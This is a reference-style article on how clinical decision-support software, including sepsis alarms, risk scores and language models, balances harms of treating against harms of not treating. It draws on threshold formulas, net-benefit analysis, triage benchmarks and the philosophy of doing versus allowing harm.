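# Acting versus refraining in clinical decision-support AI

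## Acting and refraining in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient an alert, a risk estimate or a recommendation about care. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace it back to the 1970s, when the programs were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were seldom used outside universities. Many such programs now run inside the electronic health record, the file in which a hospital keeps a patient's measurements, prescriptions and notes. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, covers programs as different as breast-screening reminders and stroke alarms.

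A recommendation about care can harm a patient in two ways. A harm of intervention occurs when the patient gets a test, a drug or a transfer to intensive care and suffers from it. A harm of omission occurs when the patient doesn't get one of these and suffers something it would have prevented. Unless the software becomes more accurate, making one kind of harm less common tends to make the other more common, so the people who build or use the software have to decide, knowingly or not, how much weight to give each.

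### Alarms, risk scores and language models

An alarm runs in the background of the health record and fires when the data meet some condition. The simplest alarms follow if-then rules written by medical experts. One of the FDA's examples is a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. Other alarms use machine learning to find statistical patterns in past records instead of following rules that people wrote. Warnings about drug combinations are among the most widespread forms of decision support, and Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of hospital inpatients encounter at least one potentially harmful combination.

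Alerts also differ in how hard they are to ignore. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* separates active alerts, which require the user to act, from passive ones, which pop up but require no action. Clinicians who see too many trivial alerts start to dismiss all alerts, including important ones. Sutton and colleagues call this alert fatigue. A needless alert for one patient can therefore contribute to missed care for another.

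A risk score turns several facts about a patient into one number. *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools* puts the whole family under one name, from rules that a nurse can apply by hand to the most elaborate machine-learning models. A hand-worked example is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. It gives points for breathing rate, oxygen level, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and then adds them up. The total recommends nothing by itself. The recommendation comes from a second chart that attaches a response to each range of totals. (A hospital that connects the score to a pager and picks a cut-off has built an alarm, so these categories overlap.)

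Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and answer questions in prose. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) report in *First, do NOHARM* that 66% of American physicians use them, often for a second opinion. Unlike an alarm, a chatbot responds only when asked, and its answer is rarely a single yes or no. For 100 cases in which a generalist had put a question to a specialist, Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions a physician might plausibly take, about 42 per case. A chatbot's answer includes some of these actions and leaves out the rest, so it can be wrong both in what it includes and in what it omits.

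### A patient who may have sepsis

Sepsis is a good example of why software complicates the difference between acting and refraining. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline on the condition (Prescott, Antonelli et al., 2026), defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates roughly 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Treatment is urgent, and the diagnosis is often unclear.

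A hypothetical 71-year-old woman had a hip replacement two days ago. She breathes 22 times a minute, her oxygen saturation is 95% without extra oxygen, her systolic blood pressure is 108, her pulse is 104, her temperature is 38.3 °C and she is fully alert. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives two points for her breathing rate and one each for her oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 6. Her doctor thinks of pneumonia, but a blood clot in the lung would explain these signs about as well.

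The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) classify this as "possible sepsis", meaning that suspicion is moderate and another diagnosis is also likely. Their recommendations depend on how strong the suspicion is. If sepsis were probable, she should get antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. Since it is only possible and she is not in shock, her doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned about infection. If infection were unlikely, they should withhold antibiotics and monitor her closely. The panel rated the evidence for each of these recommendations as very low in certainty.

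Either mistake could harm her. If she has sepsis, each hour without treatment is a risk. If she has a clot, the antibiotics won't treat it and may cause harm themselves. Hallie Prescott, the guideline's lead author, told CHEST Physician that the field had not really thought about the off-target effects of antibiotics before, and pointed to drugs that deplete healthy gut bacteria, an effect associated with worse outcomes. Treating first can also make the diagnosis less clear. Prescott and colleagues describe results from 325 emergency patients whose suspected sepsis had already affected their circulation. Blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, were positive in 31.4% before antibiotics and in 19.4% of samples taken a median of 70 minutes after them.

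### Care, advice and output

This woman's case involves acting or refraining at three levels: the care, the advice and the software. Somebody gives her antibiotics or nobody does, the advice is to treat or to wait, and the software produces an output or doesn't. Acting or refraining at one level does not always lead to the same at the others, but sometimes it does. For example, a sepsis alarm fires, the protocol attached to it calls for antibiotics, and a nurse starts the drip.

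But suppose that her doctor describes the case to a language model, and it recommends holding the antibiotics, taking cultures, scanning her chest and deciding within three hours. The model has produced a recommendation and the doctor has followed it, but the result for her care is an omission, at least as far as antibiotics go. If she turns out to have had sepsis and gets worse in those three hours, she has suffered a harm of omission that a positive piece of advice helped to bring about. People who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it have to decide whether the advice caused this harm or allowed it.

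Now suppose that nobody consults a chatbot and the ward relies on an alarm built on qSOFA, a shorter score than NEWS2. qSOFA gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state, and two points count as positive. Our patient gets one point, for her breathing, so the alarm does not go off, even though her NEWS2 score crosses the threshold for an urgent response. Nobody has advised anybody to wait, but a nurse who knows that the alarm is running may take the empty screen as a sign that the patient does not have sepsis. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for this habit, which is so far an untested hypothesis. The FDA describes something close to it under automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to follow incorrect advice or to do nothing because no prompt came.

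The absence of an alert also depends on decisions people made long before the patient arrived, when they chose qSOFA for this ward and set the cut-off at two. Whether that makes the absence of an alert a kind of act is less obvious than it seems.

Here are some of the combinations, including one in which the software exists precisely to stop a treatment:

| Event | Software output | Content of the advice | Care that follows |
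| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis alarm fires | Yes | Treat now | Antibiotics start |
| Language model answers the doctor's question | Yes | Investigate first | Antibiotics wait up to three hours |
| Allergy alert fires when the doctor orders penicillin | Yes | Do not give this drug | No penicillin |
| qSOFA alarm does not fire | No | None, though staff may infer "no sepsis" | Antibiotics wait, unless a clinician acts unprompted |

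Time pressure affects how much the software's advice matters. The FDA treats software that detects stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm as a medical device, partly because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the recommendation. For the same reason, it oversees programs that predict a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which it distinguishes from programs that estimate someone's future risk of heart disease.

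### Errors, triage, and stopping treatment

A false positive is a flag for a patient who does not have the condition, as when the sepsis alarm fires for the woman on the ward but she has a clot instead. A false negative is a missing flag for a patient who does have it, as when she has sepsis and the qSOFA alarm does not fire.

The number of missed cases and false alarms to expect depends on the tool and on how common the condition is. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of scores on 221,429 records from before patients reached hospital. NEWS2 flagged 73.1% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left unflagged 81.6% of those without it (its specificity), but only 6.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Together, these figures imply that about 1.7% of all the patients had sepsis, or about 170 in 10,000. Of those 170, NEWS2 would flag about 125 and miss about 45.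 It would also flag about 1,800 patients without sepsis. qSOFA, with a sensitivity of 23.1%, would miss about 130 of the 170.

The guideline's panel wants highly sensitive screening tools to limit false negatives. For patients in hospital, it recommends NEWS2 and several similar scores over qSOFA. It declined to recommend a specific tool for ambulances, partly because of the large number of false positives.

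An error count shows little about which kind of harm a tool produces unless the reader knows what the tool is for. For a sepsis alarm, false positives roughly correspond to harms of intervention and false negatives to harms of omission, although a false positive may lead to nothing more than a doctor's visit to the bedside. The correspondence is reversed for an alarm that warns against a treatment. If a patient's penicillin allergy is missing from the record, the alert does not fire, the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient reacts to it, so the false negative leads to a harm of intervention. A false positive may lead to a harm of omission when the record lists an allergy the patient never had and the alert keeps her from getting a drug she needs.

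Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and under-triage means assigning a patient to less urgent care than the case needs. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a NEWS total of 1 to 4 calls for new measurements at least every four to six hours, so a man with slow internal bleeding who scores 4 may wait up to six hours for the next set. Over-triage means assigning a patient to more urgent care than the case needs. Under the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 7 or more brings a team with critical care skills, and if the cause is a panic attack, that team is unavailable to other patients.

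Small differences in measurement can move a patient across these thresholds. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians, allows a delay of up to three hours before antibiotics at a NEWS2 total of 5 or 6, and up to six hours at 1 to 4. The woman with the new hip scores 6. If her pulse were 90 and her temperature 38.0 °C, she would score 4, and the permitted delay would double to six hours.

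Withholding a treatment means not starting it, as when her doctor judges infection unlikely and prescribes no antibiotics. Withdrawing a treatment means stopping it, as when she gets the antibiotics, the scan shows a clot, and the doctor ends the course. The guideline advises stopping once another cause is demonstrated or strongly suspected. Hardly anyone sees a moral difference between withholding and withdrawing antibiotics, but many people see one with a ventilator, where either choice may be followed by death.

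### How the two harms should count

Giving equal weight to harms of intervention and harms of omission means counting a harm of a given size the same whether it results from acting or from failing to act. The two errors can still differ in how much harm they do. A day of needless antibiotics is usually a much smaller harm than a day of untreated sepsis, so someone who applies this rule will accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case. In the ambulance figures, NEWS2 produces about 14 false alarms for every case it catches. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends partly on how much harm each error does, which research can help estimate. It also depends on whether causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent an equal one, which no trial can measure.

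There are four main views on how to weigh the harms of treating against the harms of not treating. The first is to count both kinds of harm alike, by size and probability, which leads to a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating should do more good than harm. The second is to give extra weight to harm caused by an intervention, so that treatment is recommended only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by some margin. The third is to distinguish between harm that those who treat or refrain intend and harm they merely foresee. The fourth is that the software should not include any general weighting, because the patient and clinician should decide how to balance the harms.

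## The view that harms count the same however they arise

Suppose two patients on the same ward suffer equally bad kidney damage, one from an antibiotic she did not need and the other from an infection that nobody treated in time. People who hold the first of the four views think these injuries count equally against the decisions that led to them.

Two 1975 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* set out the moral argument and the arithmetic behind this view. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, the philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. People who evaluate clinical prediction tools still use a formula derived from theirs.

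### The bathtub cases

Rachels was attacking a policy statement that the American Medical Association had adopted in December 1973. It condemned mercy killing but let patients and families stop "extraordinary means" of prolonging life when death was imminent. Rachels thought doctors accepted this largely because they believed killing was worse in itself than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases that differed only in whether someone killed or let die, since any other difference might explain why people judge them differently.

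In the first case, Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, Jones stands to gain the same way and goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary, but the child drowns without his doing anything.

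Rachels asks whether Jones behaved any better than Smith, and he thinks not. If letting someone die were less bad in itself, then "I only let him die" should be at least a weak defence, and Rachels thinks it is no defence at all. He concludes that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die does not matter morally. In medicine, this means that a doctor who deliberately lets a patient die of a routinely curable illness is to blame, just as he would be if he had needlessly killed the patient. (Rachels (1979), in *Killing and Starving to Death*, called his claim the Equivalence Thesis, a name that this reference keeps for a different claim, about withholding and withdrawing treatment.)

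Rachels suggests that many people think killing is worse than letting die because the cases they hear about are unrepresentative. Most of the killings are murders, while most of the cases of letting die involve doctors acting out of compassion. These killings are worse, but the difference in motives could explain why.

Rachels has another argument that bears more directly on software. Some babies with Down's syndrome were born with a blocked intestine, and sometimes the parents and the doctor decided against a fairly simple operation and let the baby die. Babies with Down's syndrome and a healthy intestine lived. Rachels argues that this is absurd whatever one thinks about the value of such a life, because the decision was not really about the intestine. The blockage mattered only because it allowed them to let the baby die without killing it.

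A sepsis tool could produce a similar oddity. One hospital might give no antibiotics after surgery until the software recommends starting them, while another gives them to everybody with a fever until the software recommends stopping. If harm from changing course counts extra, the first hospital needs strong evidence of sepsis to start, and the second needs strong evidence against it to stop. The same woman, with the same chance of sepsis, could then get antibiotics in one hospital and not in the other because their IT departments chose different defaults. People who weigh the two harms equally avoid this because they consider only her prospects with and without the drug.

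### What one matched pair can show

The bathtub cases do refute the claim that killing is always worse than an otherwise identical case of letting die. If that claim were true, Jones would be less bad than Smith, so anyone who agrees that he isn't has to reject it.

But Rachels wants to show that the difference never matters in itself, and one pair of cases can't show that, because a factor may have no effect in one setting and a large effect in another. Turning a tap, for example, does nothing when the water is off at the mains. The malice in Rachels's cases may similarly block the difference from having an effect. If a man is ready to murder a child, it may hardly matter whether he kills the child or lets the child die.

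Suppose two doctors, neither acting from malice, each save three patients. The first spends all the available time on those three and never gets to a fourth, who dies. The second kills a fourth patient for his organs. Both doctors want to save as many people as possible, and in each case three people live and one dies, yet almost everybody would judge the second doctor far more harshly. A defender of Rachels can look for some further difference that explains this, such as the second doctor's use of a person as a source of organs. That may be right, but the defender then has to compare many pairs of cases, because Smith and Jones alone don't settle the question.

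Jones also differs from a clinician or a software team that misses a case of sepsis. He wanted the child dead, and he could have saved him in a second without giving anything up, whereas a nurse who doesn't reach one patient is usually busy with another. Readers can also easily confuse how the two men behaved, which is what Rachels asked, with what sort of men they are, and in character they really are the same.

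Some doctors would object that when they withhold treatment, the disease causes the death, not them. Rachels first replies that letting a patient die is itself something a doctor does, just as one can insult a person by not shaking his hand. His second reply is that people mind causing a death because death is usually a great evil, which it isn't when euthanasia is justified. Only the first reply applies to sepsis, where the patient wants to live and death is as bad as it usually is.

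Even so, calling something an omission does not by itself excuse it. A hospital that sets its sepsis alarm to stay quiet can't dismiss the missed cases merely because the alarm did nothing to those patients. This leaves open how much the missed cases should count against the false alarms. Rachels did not need to answer that question because he was comparing two equal and certain deaths.

### The treatment threshold

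Pauker and Kassirer's formula is for choices in which the harms are unequal and uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from four possible results. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and she either gets the treatment or doesn't. Each result has a utility, a number for how good it is:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
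| Treated | U1 | U2 |
| Not treated | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability that she has the disease, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two results, weighted by how likely they are:

Treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The benefit of treatment is U1 − U3, the amount by which a patient with the disease is better off for getting it. The harm is U4 − U2, the amount by which a patient without the disease is worse off for getting it. The two choices are equally good when

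p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p* = harm/(harm + benefit)

Above p*, treating has the higher expected utility. This threshold is 50% when the benefit and the harm are the same size, and 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm. The benefit is net of the drug's side effects in sick patients.

In this formula, the harm is a harm of intervention, and the benefit is the harm of omission that a sick patient suffers if nobody treats her. Only their sizes matter. Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a version in which the decision-maker can multiply the harm of treatment by some number, but people who hold this view can accept only some reasons for doing so. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth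 and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect such as a stroke. If a stroke and a heart attack are equally bad, the drug is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the harm of treatment counts double, the threshold rises to 20%. A person who counts harms equally can accept the doubling for a patient who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a heart attack, but not on the grounds that the drug would have caused the stroke and nobody would have caused the heart attack.

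Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of testing first and uses two thresholds instead of one. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without waiting for a test above the upper one. The sepsis guideline's three levels of suspicion have the same structure.

Software teams can also apply the formula to the wrong kind of probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that p and the utilities must be independent, and they aren't when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent. In their example, if p is the chance of a recurrent blood clot and the utilities also include the harm of a recurrence, the calculation counts the recurrence twice. Their solution is to take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must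 be to justify treatment. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents, which is how the heart drug came out at 10%. It is never higher than the classic threshold, so a team that compares a patient's risk of an event with the classic threshold may set the cut-off too high and leave people untreated who would have benefited.

### Net benefit on a ward of 1,000 patients

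A threshold helps with one patient at a time, but a hospital considering an alert wants to know whether buying it will make its patients as a group better off. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to answer this that uses the same threshold to score a whole tool.

Suppose that 1,000 patients are on the wards and 50 of them have sepsis. A yes/no alert gives these results:

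| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert fires | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Alert does not fire | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If treating a patient without sepsis does 1 unit of harm and treating a patient with sepsis does 9 units of good, the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If doctors treat everyone the alert flags and nobody else, the 40 true positives gain 360 units and the 190 false positives lose 190, so the patients are 170 units better off than if nobody had been treated.

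Net benefit is the same sum in different units. Dividing by the benefit of one correct treatment turns everything into true positives, and dividing by the number of patients makes tools comparable across hospitals. The ratio of harm to benefit equals p*/(1 − p*), the odds at the threshold, so with n for the number of patients the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. For the alert, this gives 0.040 − 0.190 × 1/9, or about 0.019. That is as good as finding 19 of the patients with sepsis and bothering nobody else. Treating nobody scores 0. Treating everybody scores 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/9, about −0.056, because 950 needless treatments cost more than 50 needed ones gain.

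Vickers and colleagues compare the odds to an exchange rate, the number of false positives that are worth one true positive. In their prostate biopsy example, a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and in effect considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. They also restate net benefit as interventions avoided, which is more natural where everyone currently gets the intervention. Compared with treating all 1,000 patients, using the sepsis alert avoids 760 needless treatments and misses 10 cases. At nine to one, those 10 missed cases offset 90 of the avoided treatments, leaving the equivalent of 670 needless treatments avoided with no case missed.

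The exchange rate is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. For this alert, some of the points are:

| Treatment threshold | Benefit per unit of harm | Follow the alert | Treat everybody | Treat nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.019 | −0.056 | 0 |
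| 20% | 4 | −0.008 | −0.188 | 0 |

The alert is the best of the three policies at any threshold between about 1.3% and 17.4%. The upper limit is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and the lower limit is the share of unflagged patients who do. If the threshold is above 17.4%, even the flagged patients are not worth treating, and if it is below 1.3%, the unflagged ones are worth treating too. So doctors whose exchange rates differ, anywhere from about 5 to 1 up to 76 to 1, can still agree to use the alert.

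One reason to prefer net benefit to the usual measures of accuracy is that it depends on the predicted risks themselves, not only on their order. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks the men correctly, so the area under the curve, a common measure of ranking, stays the same. But a man whose risk is 40% would hear that it is 4% and skip the biopsy.

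Whoever installs an alert can set its cut-off to reflect how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. A language model has to get that weighting from an instruction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models and found that their answers shifted as the stated weighting required in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

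The ward example also gives an argument for counting harms equally that doesn't depend on blame. If the 1,000 patients were asked whether they wanted the alert before anyone knew who had sepsis, each would face, as far as they could tell, a 4% chance of gaining 9 units and a 19% chance of losing 1, an expected gain of 0.17. If the person in charge counts harms of intervention double, her threshold is 2/(2 + 9), about 18%, so she switches the alert off. This worsens the prospects of all 1,000 patients, by their own estimate of how bad the harms are. It's hard to see who she has done this for. Her defenders have to argue that something matters besides the patients' prospects, such as what clinicians may do to one person in order to help another.

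### Unequal numbers of errors

Counting harms equally does not mean aiming for as many missed cases as false alarms. The alert on the ward makes 19 false alarms for every case it misses. Suppose that the hospital raises the cut-off until there are 30 of each. The total number of errors falls from 200 to 60, and the share of patients whom the alert classifies correctly rises from 80% to 94%. But the gain to patients falls from 170 units to 150, because the 160 needless treatments it avoids are worth less than the 20 cases it no longer catches. (An alert that never fired would be right about 95% of the time and help nobody.)

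Ambulance crews face this choice when they decide whether to take an injured person to a specialised trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients taken to a non-trauma hospital, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries taken to a trauma centre unnecessarily. US trauma systems aim for at most 5% under-triage but accept up to 35% over-triage because the two errors have different consequences. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if treated at a top-level trauma centre, whereas they describe over-triage as inefficiency and overuse of limited resources.

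These figures come from the American College of Surgeons, which verifies trauma centres and has changed the figures over time. According to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, the College lowered its range for over-triage in 2014 from 30–50% to 25–35%. In the manual now in force, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), the College tells centres to review how often they call out the trauma team too readily or not readily enough, but the list of things to review has no numerical target for either error. In answer to a question on its FAQ page about whether dropped requirements, such as those on under-triage, still apply, the College says that the 2022 manual stands independently of earlier ones. A new edition, released in October 2026, takes effect in October 2027. The 5% and 35% are therefore better described as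 the field's customary benchmark than as a current rule of the College.

Trauma systems rarely meet this benchmark. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world keeps under-triage that low with acceptable over-triage. Newgard and colleagues report a review that found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%.

Ontario is even further off. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) followed 281,268 injured adults there between 2009 and 2020. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% (about 23,600) were under-triaged, meaning they went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. Of the 232,295 with minor injuries and no high-risk features, 12.3% (about 28,500) were over-triaged, meaning they went to a trauma centre. If Ontario had just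 met the two benchmarks, it would have had about 1,900 under-triaged patients and 81,000 over-triaged ones. Because the actual totals are much closer to each other, someone who expected equal weighting to produce equal numbers of errors might mistake Ontario's system for a well-balanced one.

Part of the gap may have little to do with how people weigh the errors. Tillmann and colleagues list distance from a trauma centre, unfamiliarity with the guidelines, inexperience and bias related to age and gender as possible causes. When Ontario introduced new triage criteria in 2015, under-triage immediately fell by 15.2% and then rose by 2.4% a year.

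The over-triage rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The 12.3% is a share of patients with minor injuries. Tillmann and colleagues also found that 52.9% of the patients who came directly to the trauma centres had minor injuries. Ontario is well within the 35% limit by the first measure but far outside it by the second.

### Who bears the harm

Under-triage mostly harms the patient the crew took to the wrong hospital, and over-triage mostly harms whoever else needs the trauma team. Net benefit combines these harms into one number that doesn't show who was harmed.

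On the ward, 190 patients without sepsis each lose one unit, with nothing in return, so that 40 patients with sepsis can each gain nine. The net benefit would still be 0.019 if 189 of the 190 were unharmed and one had a catastrophic reaction worth 190 units. Many people think it matters whether a burden is spread thinly or falls on one person, and they can't judge the trade-off from the net benefit alone.

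The reply, which appeals to the patients' prospects, is that nobody knew beforehand who would be in which group and that everybody could expect to benefit from the alert. This argument works only if the risks are about the same for everybody. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have a chronic lung disease that keeps their breathing fast, so the alert fires for them much too often. Five of them have sepsis and the alert catches four, but it also flags 60 of the other 95. Together, these 100 patients lose 24 units, while the remaining 900 gain 194. The total is still 170, so a hospital that looks only at the total will not notice that the alert harms the patients with lung disease as a group.

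People who count harms equally have a good answer to this version of the objection. Among the flagged patients with lung disease, only 4 in 64 have sepsis, or about 6%, which is below the 10% threshold. So their view implies that doctors shouldn't treat these patients because of the alert alone, and if doctors stop doing so, the total rises from 170 to 194. The remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for groups whose risks differ. This requires someone to think of the right group, and the group must have enough patients to measure.

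The remedy does not work when helping one group requires harming another. If the hospital could not identify the patients with lung disease, the sum would favour keeping the alert, at their expense. Someone who thinks that those 100 patients have a complaint that the other 900 can't outweigh objects to adding up harms across people, which is a different disagreement from the one about acting and refraining. One could agree with Rachels about Smith and Jones and still think that small benefits to many people never justify a grave harm to one.

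### Harms outside the calculation

The four utilities in the threshold formula are all the patient's. *Decision Theory in Medicine*, a 1978 article, explains that clinical applications of the theory had mostly been about how an individual should choose, while fields such as welfare economics dealt with choices for groups. Antibiotics fit this scheme badly because each course gives resistant bacteria an advantage over other bacteria, and someone who was never on the ward may later catch a resistant infection.

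Leaving this harm out is a mistake by the standards of the view itself, since a harm is supposed to count however it arises. The formula can take it in. Let e be the harm that each course of antibiotics does to other people. Sick and well patients both get the drug, so e applies to both, and the threshold becomes

p* = (harm + e)/(harm + benefit)

With a harm of 1, a benefit of 9 and an e of 0.5, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. The alert is still worth using, because 17.4% of the patients it flags have sepsis. But it leads to 230 courses of antibiotics for a gain of 170 units before counting harm to other people, so the hospital would do better to switch the alert off if each course does more than about 0.74 units of that harm. At e = 1, the alert does 60 units more harm than good, although nothing about the patients on the ward has changed.

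The value of e is hard to estimate. Doctors can learn the harm and the benefit by following the patients they treat, but resistance harms people later and elsewhere, whom a trial of a sepsis alert would not follow. Alert fatigue raises a similar problem within a single hospital, because a hospital that records only what happened to the 190 will miss the harm their false alarms do to later patients.

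## The view that causing harm is worse than allowing it

People who hold this view think that a doctor needs a stronger reason to injure a patient than to let her suffer an equal injury. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing. It implies that the risk of causing kidney damage with an antibiotic should count more heavily in the decision than the risk of failing to prevent the same damage from an infection, even if both would be equally bad for the patient.

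### Foot and Quinn on rights

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a hospital with a small supply of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. She thinks the hospital should save the five, but that it may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save several people. She argues that our negative duty not to injure people is generally stricter than our positive duty to help them. Making the serum would mean injuring one person to help others, whereas the hospital with the drug only has to choose whom to help.

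Foot has a case that rules out one possible defense of Rachels, that killing for the serum is worse only because it uses a person as a source of material. Five patients will live if the hospital manufactures a certain gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death is of no use to anyone, but Foot still thinks making the gas is quite different from giving the scarce drug to the five, and that the patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued. The fumes are a side effect, so this case is closer than the serum case to a drug harming someone who didn't need it.

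Foot claims only that the size of the harm doesn't always decide whether injuring one person to help others is wrong. She doesn't conclude that it is always wrong, whatever the numbers.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives a further reason for thinking that rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* quotes the central passage. If killing and letting die counted the same, other people would be allowed to destroy a man's body whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose. His objection would make no difference, because only the balance of gains and losses would count. Quinn thinks that a person's body is really his own only if his say over it can sometimes override the greater needs of others.

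Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this would justify giving priority to almost any set of rights, such as rights concerning the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to answer this objection by arguing that for our bodies and belongings to be ours, we need protection both from other people's harmful effects on them and from demands that we use them for other people's benefit. That explains why the line falls between doing and allowing. However, a doctor on duty has largely given up the second protection, and a hospital's antibiotics aren't much like somebody's body.

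Quinn also answers the bathtub cases, arguing that the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify an act, while blame for an unjustified act depends more on motive and expected harm. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. So Smith and Jones can be equally wicked even if killing is generally harder to justify than letting die. This seems right to me as a reading of the doctrine's scope, and it matters for software because a hospital choosing a cut-off is asking what it can justify, not whom to blame.

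### "First, do no harm"

Doctors often express a similar idea with the maxim "first, do no harm". The maxim isn't in the Hippocratic oath. The closest ancient source, the Hippocratic *Epidemics*, tells the doctor to help, or at least to do no harm, which puts helping first. Taken literally, the maxim would rule out surgery, because operating requires wounding the patient.

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979, separate non-maleficence, the duty not to inflict harm, from beneficence, the duty to help. They consider non-maleficence often the stricter duty, but they refuse to rank it first in every case because the sizes of the harm and the benefit also matter. If an injection causes slight swelling but saves a life, the duty to help should take priority. On their account, the duty not to harm can at most add weight to one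 side of a decision, and neither they nor Foot and Quinn say how much.

### When the risk and the benefit fall on the same patient

In Foot's cases, the hospital injures one person to help others. In most medicine, the person who might be harmed is the same person the treatment is meant to help. Antibiotics, for example, may harm the woman with the new hip, but they may also save her.

Quinn's argument is about a person's say over her own body, which gives her a right against harm she hasn't agreed to. If a patient understands the risk and agrees to the antibiotics, that right gives the doctor no reason to hold back. If she refuses, the doctor may not treat her, however good the odds. The argument gives the doctor no reason to count the drug's harms double in either case. The doctrine therefore seems to support asking for consent much better than it supports a higher treatment threshold.

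Consent on a real ward is less complete than this. Sepsis can leave people confused, and a patient who agrees to antibiotics may not know that about 83% of flagged patients don't have sepsis. But when a patient can't answer, the doctor has to ask what the patient would have wanted. In the example of the 1,000 patients, each flagged patient can expect to gain about 0.74 units from treatment, so it's hard to see why the patient would want the doctor to count the harm twice.

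The doctrine applies more plausibly to the people who later catch resistant infections, because they never consented to the risk. Suppose that each course of antibiotics does 0.5 units of harm to other people. The alert still produces a gain of 55 units if this harm is counted once, but counting it double raises the treatment threshold to 20% and produces a loss of 60 units. Someone who applied the doctrine only to harms without consent would therefore not double the patient's own risks, but would still switch the alert off.

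A doctor also has a duty to help her patients, which a passer-by lacks. Foot argues that even the strictest duty to help weighs less than a duty not to injure, since a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children. The victim there is again a third party, so the example doesn't settle what a doctor may risk for the patient's own sake. But Foot also says that an actor who doesn't turn up generally spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. A doctor who ignores her pager seems similar, because everyone on the ward has planned on her coming. If so, many harms of omission in hospitals are harms that somebody does, and they deserve the extra weight given to causing harm.

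### Whether the doctrine reaches software

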